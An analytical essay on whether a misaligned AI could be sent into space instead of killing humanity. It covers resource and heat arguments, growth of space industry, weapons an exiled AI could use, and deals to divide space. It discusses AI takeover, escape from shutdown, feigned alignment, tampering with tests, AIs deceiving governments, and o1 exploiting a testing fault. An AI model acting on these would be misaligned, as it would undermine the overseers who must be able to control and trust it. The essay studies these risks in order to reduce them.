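Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI can use both Earth and the asteroids, and it will collect anything that yields more resources than collecting it uses up. *Can the AI be satisfied*, in the online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares this to what people have done to chimpanzees. Few people want to harm chimpanzees and many want to protect them, but people have destroyed much of their habitat for wood and land despite already having plenty of territory.

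This follows if the AI doesn't care about people at all and has one of Mohseni's insatiable goals. The supplement argues that an AI with many goals is likely to have an insatiable one, because it needs only one that it can't fully satisfy. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend extra energy checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

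The example of the red car is logically sound, but it assumes that the AI keeps trying to become slightly more certain it has achieved its goal, however much effort that takes. Many people lock their front door and go to bed without hiring guards. An AI might likewise treat a goal as finished when it is very probably achieved, or stop when the next improvement is too small to be worth the effort. Yudkowsky replies that a lazy AI might still build a helper that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

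Yudkowsky also makes a stronger, commercial argument. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training an AI to solve them tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but a fault in the testing system had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault that let it start the program itself, and it made the program print the answer.

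That test is evidence that o1 persists at a task, but not that it wants unlimited resources, because the task ended once o1 had the answer. Even if most AIs are easily satisfied, the commercial argument is still a problem for removal. AIs that leave quietly earn nothing for their developers, who will keep building new ones until they get one that stays and works hard. The next AI may therefore behave differently from one that was content to go to Mars.

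An AI that could get more from Earth's sunlight than people could make for it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading with them. People might hope that trade would protect them, because economists have shown that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the less productive of two countries saves five hours of work by trading hot dogs for buns, and the more productive one saves an hour. But that result assumes that both countries keep their land and their workers. Many horses were no longer worth their feed once cars could do their work.

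### Expansion starts at home

The supplement also argues that an AI that needed only a few solar systems might still kill everyone, because it would start on Earth and take what it needed for its first rockets and factories from there.

Waste heat could quickly make this dangerous. People use about 20 trillion watts, roughly 1/9,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If machines running on fusion doubled this energy use every year, within ten years they would release heat equal to about a tenth of that sunlight. That would warm the surface by roughly 10°C, before counting the effects of melting ice and extra water vapour. In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also considers the byproducts of rapid industrial growth a more important danger to people than a Dyson sphere.

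An AI could avoid most of this damage by moving its heavy industry into space early. This would slow its growth at first, so its decision would depend on how much it minded the delay.

### People might build a rival

Soares gives another reason for an AI to kill people, which applies even if it doesn't want their resources. People who have built one superintelligence may build another, and the new one could compete with the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them forever, especially as they would try to evade it.

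A commenter on Soares's post replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person without using much energy compared with what people's bodies already use. It could also destroy the most advanced chip factories and prevent anyone from rebuilding them. Both would take far fewer resources than securing all of space against a rival, so the threat of a rival doesn't on its own give a very powerful AI a good reason to kill everyone. That threat matters more for a weaker AI, which might not trust its own police.

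An AI that polices people isn't leaving them alone. Even if it moved its other operations to Mars, it would have a reason to keep part of itself on Earth, or to take away people's ability to build advanced AI before it left.

### What sparing Earth would cost

For his figure of half a billionth, Yudkowsky assumes that an AI could spare Earth by leaving a gap in its solar collectors, but heat makes sparing Earth harder than that. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would tend to either overheat or block too much of Earth's sunlight, and a complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would trap heat and warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

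*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) offers a compromise. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. Peters told pv magazine that it would cover 22% of the full sphere. If power is proportional to the area covered, an AI using this design would give up nearly four-fifths of the power it could get from a complete sphere to protect Earth's climate. A superintelligence might find a better design, or shade Earth to keep it cool. But an AI that wanted all the Sun's light would have to give up at least half a billionth of it to spare Earth, and possibly far more.

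Materials raise a similar problem. Earth receives a tiny share of the sunlight but contains about half the mass of the inner Solar System's planets and moons. Even Peters's partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than 50 times the mass of the entire asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expects the robot factories to be. An AI would have to take a planet apart to get it. Venus probably contains enough, so the AI could still leave Earth alone, but it would give up a large part of the rock and metal within easy reach.

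The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. An AI that could travel between them and expected to use the whole galaxy could leave people the entire Solar System and lose no more than one part in 100 billion of its resources. That is a smaller share than it would lose by leaving the gap in Yudkowsky's Dyson sphere.

Leaving people alone would mainly delay such an AI, because it would have to build its first spacecraft without wrecking Earth. Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year, and that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. A month is one part in 60 billion of the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left, so a patient AI could lose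 very little by waiting. Both estimates of the delay are guesses, though, because the technology for expanding through a galaxy doesn't exist.

Keeping people alive would take even fewer resources than preserving Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone, or about 1/220,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. An AI trying to spare people with as few resources as possible might confine them rather than leave them alone.

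### Would slight concern for people be enough?

Christiano and Greenblatt both argue, against Soares, that even a very weak preference for people's survival could be enough for an AI to spare them if doing so takes less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually have. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI might pick up some concern for people during training, or expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive.

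Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people at about 85%, but thinks that in roughly a fifth of cases this would not be enough to keep them alive. After including possible deaths during the takeover itself and the chance that an AI actively wants to harm people, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would cause human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all people on average. This is one of the more optimistic estimates in the debate.

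These estimates are rough. In the earlier discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, then revised this to about 20%. A reader of the *Notes* who accepted the basic argument put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible deals with aliens.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's supplement, explains why. An AI could have many humanlike preferences without wanting people to live freely, and its other preferences would distort any concern it did have. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to change them. An AI that cared about people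 getting what they want might grant every wish, including one person's wish to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a related objection, that if weak preferences matter, so do strange preferences for doing something else with Earth. Greenblatt replied that an AI could satisfy many of those and still keep people alive using few resources. Greenblatt also thinks this kind of kindness is fairly natural, since even people who care mainly about total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

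Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument about whether people would flourish, because that requires the AI to care about them in quite a specific way. But many different kinds of concern could lead an AI to keep some people alive, so Greenblatt and Christiano have the stronger argument about whether anyone would survive at all. Being left alone on a habitable Earth is an intermediate case. The AI wouldn't need to understand what is good for people, but it would have to value their independence, or at least dislike interfering with them, more than it valued the planet.

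An AI's concern for people could still fail to protect them if the AI were impatient. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.99, a month's delay loses about one part in 1,200 of everything the AI hopes to gain, which is nearly a million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs should be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals, and Saklakov's formulas imply the same. The most dangerous AI may be one that is patient enough to want control but needs to grow quickly for some other reason.

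Competition between AIs could provide that reason. A few days' delay hardly matters to one AI that controls everything, but an AI racing others could lose a large share of space to them by slowing down to protect Earth. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make any such race short. If Christiano is right, several AIs that all cared slightly about people might destroy Earth anyway, unless they could agree to slow down together.

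## Could an AI in space later threaten Earth?

In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for *Wired*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how machines could end up alone in space without being exiled, and later turn on Earth. He expected robot-run companies to move some factories and hazardous research to the asteroid belt, which has plenty of minerals and no safety rules. A small "seed colony" of robots could build everything it needed there, including copies of itself. People would still control these operations through the parent companies. But if a company went out of business and left its research division in space unsupervised, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

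Moravec thought these machines would keep competing with one another, as their makers had programmed them to do. They would use up the nearby materials and sunlight, develop faster than the machines on Earth, and eventually want Earth for their own purposes. He did not expect humanity to last long after that, though he was cheerful about this because he saw the robots as humanity's children.

These exiles come back because they have outgrown their new home, not because they resent or fear people. Outgrowing it raises V, the gain from a successful attack. The weakest part of the story is its reliance on competition. Machines with rivals have to keep growing to keep up, but a single AI in control of its own domain could stop whenever it liked. Moravec also thought robots would seldom fight each other, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". This is little reassurance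 for people, since a far stronger attacker would waste little energy fighting them.

### How fast a space industry could grow

Moravec's seed colony is an example of self-replicating industry, a set of machines that can make more of every machine in the set. Each new machine helps build more, so the industry grows exponentially until it runs short of a resource. Engineers call the ability to do this without outside supplies "closure".

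Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from a NASA summer study, designed a factory that would start on the Moon as a 100-ton seed and make 100 tons of its own parts a year. They calculated that after 18 years it could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. That figure depends on all the existing machines working together on each new unit, which would make the factory double about every eight months. If each unit built only its own copy, the factory would double once a year and produce about 13 million tons a year after 18 years. The one-year copying time was a trial value.

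Studies that Freitas and Zachary cite found that particular kinds of space factory could make 90–96% of what they needed. Earth would have to send the rest, such as microelectronics and ball bearings, which are much harder to make. Even at 96%, doubling a million-ton factory would take 40,000 tons of imported parts. As long as the exiled AI can't make its own chips, whoever supplies them can stop its industry from growing.

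Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose landing only 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones out of poor lunar alloys, and later generations would improve until the sixth could make everything locally, including chips. If the industry's energy use then tripled every year, it would overtake that of the United States in about 11 years. The tripling is an assumption, and their model depends heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. With the 3D printers on sale when they wrote, a generation could take ten years instead of the two they hoped for.

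The most careful recent estimate of industrial growth concerns Earth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast they could expand if robots did all the work. It found that the economy would double about once a year, because nearly all its output could go into building more factories and robots. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

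| Source | What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | A lunar factory | Eight months to a year |
| Metzger and colleagues | A space industry that no longer needs Earth | About eight months |
| Binder | A fully automated economy on Earth | About a year, or 20 months if it reinvests half its output |
| Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* | Robot production today | About three years |

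Real robot makers grow more slowly than those in the models, partly because they need new factories and precision parts. The supply of gear components alone currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. An AI exiled to space would also lack the suppliers, air and water that Binder's industries rely on. A doubling time of one year is therefore optimistic for a space industry using today's methods, though a superintelligence might invent better ones.

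### When the exile would catch up

Suppose the exile's industry starts at size 1 and grows at a continuous rate g, while the economy of its former home starts at size K and grows at rate h. After t years their sizes are e^(gt) and Ke^(ht). They are equal when e^((g − h)t) = K, so the exile catches up after

t = ln(K) / (g − h).

An economy that doubles every D years has a continuous growth rate of ln(2)/D, or about 0.693/D. Suppose the home economy starts a million times larger than the exile's and doubles every 20 years, so its growth rate h is about 0.035. If the exile's economy doubles every year, its growth rate g is about 0.693, and it catches up in ln(1,000,000)/(g − h) = 13.8/0.658, or about 21 years.

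| Exile doubles every | Home doubles every | Exile catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 20 years | 133 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 40 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | Never |
| 2 years | 1 year | Never |

Earth's head start matters less than the growth rates. Cutting Earth's initial lead, K, from a million to a thousand only halves the time the AI needs to catch up, and raising it from a million to a billion lengthens that time by half. A millionth of the world's energy use is about 20 megawatts, which ten of Freitas and Zachary's seeds could supply.

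The home economy could double faster than every 20 years. If AI can run mines and factories in space, it can probably run them on Earth too, and Binder's figures suggest that the home could then grow as fast as the exile. The exile would not catch up while this lasted, but an Earth economy whose energy use doubled every year would overheat the planet within about a decade. Suppose both sides double every year for ten years and then the home stops growing. The exile is still a million times smaller, but if it keeps doubling every year, it catches up 20 years later. A home economy confined to Earth can therefore delay being overtaken by an exile that keeps growing, but can't prevent it.

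An exile that matches the home's size may still be unable to defeat it. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win across such a distance, the exile has to keep growing for another ln(10)/(g − h) years. That is about 22 years for the exile that doubles every five years, but only three and a half for the one that doubles every year, so even a large defensive advantage delays a fast-growing exile very little. A weapon that let the exile win with a tenth of the home's resources would bring the danger forward by the same number of years.

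### Asteroids and lasers

An AI in space might be able to use a diverted asteroid as a weapon against Earth, because most of the destructive energy would come from the asteroid's own motion and the AI would only have to steer it. In 2022, to test a way of protecting Earth, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and changed its orbit. Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before the impact, points out that fast-moving objects in space can do immense violence. It argues that whether people should want this technology depends largely on whether activity in space makes war more or less likely.

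Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* makes a good case that asteroids would be poor weapons. The defender would probably already know about any asteroid big enough to use, and could push it off course again with similar technology. Asteroids are also slow. Even an exceptionally fast one, travelling at 240,000 miles an hour, would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Arguments like these have changed some minds. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* reports that it led the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to revise, in December 2024, a page that had quoted a warning that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century.

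The more warning a defender has, the less it needs to change an asteroid's speed. Pushing an asteroid sideways by the radius of Earth takes a change of about 3 metres a second with 24 days left, but only about 2 centimetres a second with ten years left. The case against asteroid weapons is strongest when the two sides are about equally capable. An exile with a thousand times Earth's industry could send many asteroids at once and keep correcting their courses, and the defender might be unable to stop them even if it saw them all coming.

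Founders Pledge considers powerful beam weapons a faster alternative. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are. No warning could reach Earth before the laser beam itself, so people would have to notice the laser while the exile was building it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a proposal posted online, describes a laser with a beam wider than Earth. A commenter replied that such a laser would be thin and fragile, and that a defender on Earth could wreck it with a projectile costing far less. That may be right for a laser near Earth, but a projectile sent to the asteroid belt would take months to arrive, and the laser could fire on it or on Earth in the meantime. However, a beam spreads as it travels, so a more distant laser has to be larger to do the same damage, which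 makes it easier to spot.

An AI exiled to space may not need weapons to threaten Earth. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2018) argues that aggressive movements would find it easier to spread their ideas between the stars by radio, or as self-reproducing software, than to send an army. The same is true within the Solar System, where an AI on Mars could send malicious code or persuasive messages to Earth in minutes. People could block these only by refusing to receive its transmissions, which would also end any trade with it.

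### Does expansion into space cause wars?

Some writers think that settling space would lead to war even if the settlers were human. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that the annihilation of humanity could become more likely in a colonised universe. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains the argument, which starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher's view that people with no authority over them would fight over scarce goods, out of fear and for reputation. Torres argues that no authority could keep order in space because distant colonies would take too long to reach, their inhabitants would evolve into different species with different ways of thinking, and their weapons would be too powerful for deterrence to work reliably.

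Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark skies* argues that colonies in space would themselves be a severe threat. Deudney is more concerned with the Solar System than with distant stars, and he expects settlements there to grow apart from Earth and then come into conflict with it, with diverted asteroids among the weapons. Earth's strong gravity would put it at a disadvantage. Sending a kilogram away from Earth takes about five times as much energy as sending one away from Mars, while anything falling towards Earth speeds up on the way. Deudney would put off settling space for at least a few centuries.

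An exiled AI would meet some of these conditions immediately. A misaligned AI already has different aims when it leaves, whereas human colonists might take thousands of years to become as different from people on Earth as Torres fears.

The opposing view is that distance prevents conflict. Philosophical Disquisitions replies to Torres that isolated colonies with their own resources have nothing to fight over and not much reason to care about neighbours 200 light years away. Ćirković adds that a defender would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars, since it could see the attackers coming, have supplies close by, and destroy whatever they had come to steal. An attacker seeking resources would do better to take one of the billions of undefended stars.

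These replies are convincing about other stars but much less so about Mars or the asteroid belt. Ćirković describes delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System as "rather trivial", and makes an exception to the defender's advantage when one side has far better technology. An exile that had been growing faster than its old home for decades could easily have such technology. A reply to Deudney in The Space Review makes a point that weakens arguments on both sides. France and Germany always share a border, but the distance between Mars and Earth varies from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometres, so theories based on Earth's geography may not apply. One of those theories is Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, which would rise and fall roughly every two years between Mars and Earth.

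Ćirković also doubts that advanced machines would be aggressive, because he traces aggression to natural selection and expects later forms of intelligence to lose it. Moravec's warning assumes instead that competition in space would be a new kind of natural selection. One of Ćirković's examples supports Moravec. He argues that an AI that aims to make spaceships would quickly defeat one that aims to make paperclips, and would be more likely to fill the universe with its descendants. If so, selection among machines in space would favour those that expand, which is a reason to worry about many competing exiles but less of a reason to worry about a single one.

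### Would a defensive AI have to expand as well?

The online proposal about defensive AI assumes a world with several superintelligences, some of them working for people. Companies, armies and governments would control the friendly ones and might lack the interest or authority to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped into space could then gather far more resources than the defenders had on Earth and build a weapon they could not stop. The proposal concludes that the defenders must control enough resources to defeat anything that others could build with the rest.

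The catch-up formula supports the basic worry, since defenders who stay on Earth eventually stop growing. But the rule has no obvious stopping point. The commenter who thought a space laser would be fragile also expected Earth to have the advantage at first, and someone replied that the same argument would apply to an AI further out. Defenders who occupied the asteroid belt would have to worry about the outer planets, and then about the nearest stars. Ćirković's argument suggests that if defence is much easier than attack across light years, defenders who controlled most of the Solar System might not need to chase an exile beyond it.

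Defenders would also have to start early. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. With a ten-year head start, the exile would produce 1,024 times as much. Defenders growing at the same rate would stay that far behind unless they began with a seed of about 100,000 tons instead of 100. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first country to build a self-expanding space industry could likewise keep its lead over the others permanently.

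The defenders would have to expand into space alongside the AI, rather than leave it alone there for a few decades and then see how it behaved. This would defeat much of the purpose of sending it there, because both would be claiming asteroids and sunlight in the same region. The AI would also find it hard to tell a defensive industry from preparations for an attack. Fear of an attack could make it strike first, even if it had been content with its share. An agreement to limit growth on both sides would ease this problem, but only if each side could trust the other to keep it.

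A smaller defence would preserve more of the separation. Telescopes could watch for diverted asteroids and large construction projects, and interceptors near Earth could stop a few incoming objects, without taking anything the exile needed. This might be enough if the exile grew slowly or stopped growing once it had what it wanted. If it kept doubling in size every year, this defence would protect Earth for only a few extra years.

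Full defensive expansion would also require people to give a second AI enough industry to defeat the first. If they could trust an AI with that much power, they might have been able to use it to control the misaligned one on Earth. The proposal acknowledges that its plan works only if people can align such an AI, and it also cites the danger as a reason to pause AI development. Even a trustworthy defender would need supervision for as long as it stayed in space. Moravec's wildlife began as the research division of a human-controlled company and became dangerous after the company closed.

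## Could people and an AI keep an agreement to divide space?

If an AI in space and the people defending Earth both kept expanding to protect themselves, they would eventually compete for the same asteroids. They could try to avoid this by agreeing in advance who gets which parts of space. Space is easy to divide, unlike a throne that two princes want. The much harder problem would be making both sides respect the division after one of them had become far stronger.

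### Two fictional deals

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, an American company slows down to make its AI safe, and by 2028 it has a superintelligence called Safer-4 that serves the executives and officials who control it. China has a weaker one, DeepCent-2, which pretends to serve China, but its actual goals are to gather resources and work on research problems forever. DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few per cent of space.

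Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the agreement, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips run Consensus-1, anyone who broke the agreement would have to fight that AI. Safer-4 tells the White House about all of this. Chinese leaders think they are signing an ordinary peace treaty and lose power in a coup two years later.

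A follow-up scenario from 2026, written with help from the same team, gives the misaligned AIs more to bargain with. An American AI called Agent-4 escapes a shutdown, spreads copies of itself around the world and joins forces with a Chinese AI, Deep-2. They gain control of weapons and start making dangerous viruses, but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and a third AI, Elara-3, manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 enforces this deal too.

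Three-quarters of space is a lot to give AIs that would probably lose a war. In Fearon's model, people facing a 10% chance of defeat would agree to it only if the war itself would do them harm equal to at least 65% of the value of everything at stake. That is possible, because most people care far more about surviving on Earth than about distant galaxies. The follow-up gives a similar explanation. Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and dislikes risk, and the other two AIs know this and ask for more than their strength would justify.

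These scenarios show what their authors find plausible, and are not evidence that such a deal would work. They also give each other little support, because the follow-up borrowed Consensus-1 from AI 2027 after attempts at an ending without it ran into problems. Part of the reason the follow-up depicts a future in which the deal holds is that this future was easier to work out. AI 2027 describes itself as "a forecast, not a recommendation". Its team has since published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this plan the United States and China verifiably slow down, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a deal "between all major world powers". Governments would make that deal with each other before any AI was strong enough to demand a share of space.

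### Freeing an AI that keeps its word

Another proposal, posted online, relies on the AI's character instead of an enforcer. People would look for an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations and could quickly make itself powerful enough to take over the world. They would offer it freedom and half the universe. In return, it would destroy every attempt to build a rival AI for 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible, and then leave with its half. If it refused, it could keep running on its isolated computer for a while, but people would eventually pause it.

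The proposal is attractive because people would only have to make an AI that keeps its promises, not one that also shares human values or obeys orders. It includes a guess that if intelligence evolved on many planets, at least one in ten billion human-level minds would be honourable enough, and that far fewer would share human values.

A test for a trait this rare must be almost perfect. Suppose people test ten billion minds, only one of which is honourable, and the test wrongly passes one in a million of the others. About 10,000 dishonourable minds will pass along with the honourable one. For a mind that passes to have an even chance of being honourable, the test could wrongly pass only one in ten billion. Dishonourable minds would also try to pass, since they would promise anything to be set free. Learning to create honourable AIs instead of searching for them could improve these odds,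 and the proposal describes this as the main challenge. By its own account, it has no version that people could carry out before somebody else built a dangerous AI.

The plan also postpones removal for the first thousand years, during which the AI would have to stay close enough to stop people from building rivals. Nobody could force it to leave when the time was up.

### Why an AI might doubt people's promises

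Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with weaker AIs that hide their misaligned aims and work towards them strategically. Redwood focuses on schemers with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because they have few good alternatives to a deal and could help people stop more dangerous AIs later. Under a deal, such an AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. In return it would get money to spend on its own aims, as long as the spending did no harm. Redwood mentions that the AI might use the money to launch self-replicating spacecraft, so a deal like this could pay for an AI's departure.

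The AI would have good reasons to doubt the offer. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue if people break the agreement. It will normally forget the negotiations, but people will remember whatever it revealed in them. Developers can also train AIs to believe false things, so it can't be sure that the deal is real. It may know that Nigeria handed over Charles Taylor after promising him safety.

Redwood suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees have a legal duty to represent the AI's interests. The company would pay the foundation, so the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

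The less an AI trusts people to honour a deal, the larger the share it will require. Suppose it has a chance p of seizing everything and believes that people will honour a deal with probability r. If it gets nothing when a takeover fails or people break their word, and values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept only a share of at least p/r.

| AI's chance of taking everything | Share it needs if it is 90% sure people will pay | If it is 50% sure | If it is 25% sure |
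|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | 44% | 80% | No share is enough |

Redwood expects powerful AIs that always value more resources to ignore people's offers and try to take over. The bottom row shows how an AI could choose takeover even if people were willing to give away everything. Raising the offer may not help, since an AI may find a very generous promise harder to believe. Deals are much easier with an AI that is fairly quickly satisfied, because it would value a safe quarter of space almost as much as all of it.

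### Why people might doubt an AI's promises

People would have to deliver much of their side of the bargain first, by giving the AI freedom, chips and launches, and then rely on the AI to keep its side. If its industry grew faster than Earth's, people would depend more on its promise while becoming less able to enforce it.

People may also be unable to check the AI's intentions before it leaves. In AI 2027, American officials warn China that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and supply tests to prove it, but the tests find nothing wrong when the Chinese run them. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran, since it could have tampered with the results. The scenario is fictional, but anyone who tested an AI on computers it protected would have the same problem.

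For weaker AIs, Redwood proposes that people keep records of what the AI did and later use better tools to find out whether it cheated. This gives the AI a reason to behave as long as people are holding its reward. The method wouldn't work on an AI that already had its reward and was using it to build factories on Mars.

A sincere AI might also change its mind. According to the proposal for an honourable AI, a thousand years could feel like more than a million to an AI that thinks quickly, and the AI would alter itself many times in that period. The proposal's answer is that a careful mind can preserve its own character much more easily than people can give a new mind the right values. That seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it on any mind for nearly that long. The AI would also have made its promise knowing that people would pause it if it refused, and some otherwise honest minds may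 not feel bound by a promise made under such pressure.

### Would trade work better than a promise?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a bare promise of safety isn't credible from either side. If people and an AI signed a contract not to attack each other, and the AI then destroyed humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. If people instead gave AIs a legal right not to be shut down, AIs would expect them to withdraw it, because people would have to give something up to honour it and would gain little in return.

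Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that people and AIs could both profit from many small exchanges. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, and later supply another. Courts can enforce deals of this size. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 points to each side. A surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 points to the attacker, and a war in which both sides attack is worth 1,000 to each. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more from trade than it would have from a surprise attack.

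This calculation values distant exchanges as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that the sides needed more exchanges, but that is true only if the sides are patient. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. The patience required depends on how often the sides trade. If they trade every day, they can value next year about 20% less than this year and still prefer trade, but if they trade once a year, they can value it only about 0.06% less.

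Both sides also have to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. In their model, the more valuable trade is, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will stay peaceful. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough.

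Studies of people suggest that trade can encourage peace between groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in neither case was one group far more capable than the other, as a superintelligence would be compared with people.

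### Can trade survive separation?

Trade keeps the peace in this model only if neither side knows when the trade will end. If both sides know that the AI will leave for good on a certain date, a surprise attack is worth more than the remaining trade once fewer than 1,667 exchanges are left. Each side can foresee this and has a reason to strike first, so the peace can break down long before the AI leaves.

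The AI's new home can prevent this if it is valuable enough. With 100 exchanges left, the remaining trade is worth 300 points, so the AI would need to expect at least 4,700 points from its life in space. Almost all of its incentive to keep the peace would then come from its new home rather than from trade.

Some trade could continue after the AI left. An AI on Mars could send vaccine designs to Earth by radio, but people might not have much to send back. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI hires people to maintain its servers so that it can use its scarce chips for more valuable work. This can make sense even if the AI would be better at maintenance. But people can't easily repair servers on Mars, and they could sell the AI chips and precision parts only until it learned to make its own.

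Separation would also reduce one threat to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve, because it would value the energy more than anything people could do with it. An AI with plenty of its own sunlight would have less reason to do that. A partial separation, with the AI's industry in space and regular trade with Earth, might therefore be more stable than living together or cutting all contact. But trade needs open communication links, which the AI could also use to spread malicious code or manipulate people.

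A partly separated AI would also be hard to regulate. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance of power. An AI with its own region of space could do all three, and people would be too far away to stop it.

### What else could hold the agreement together?

An enforcer like Consensus-1 would make the agreement depend less on either side's honesty, but people would need to know what it would actually enforce. In both scenarios, the AIs design it themselves and deceive several governments about its purpose. If people could build a trustworthy enforcer on their own, they could probably have made the first AI trustworthy too. One reply is that enforcing a boundary is simpler than looking after human welfare, and that two AIs with opposing aims would catch each other's tampering.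 But they might not catch or report changes that benefited both of them at people's expense. Even in the follow-up scenario, the AIs aren't sure they have given Consensus-1 the right goals.

Setting up an enforcer would also be slow and expensive. In the follow-up, making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and try to keep hidden computers below 5% of the total. The chips would have to go wherever the AI went. In AI 2027, governments convert the chip factories on Earth to make only compliant chips. An AI that built its own factories in the asteroid belt could eventually have more chips than the enforcer, unless the enforcer controlled those factories too.

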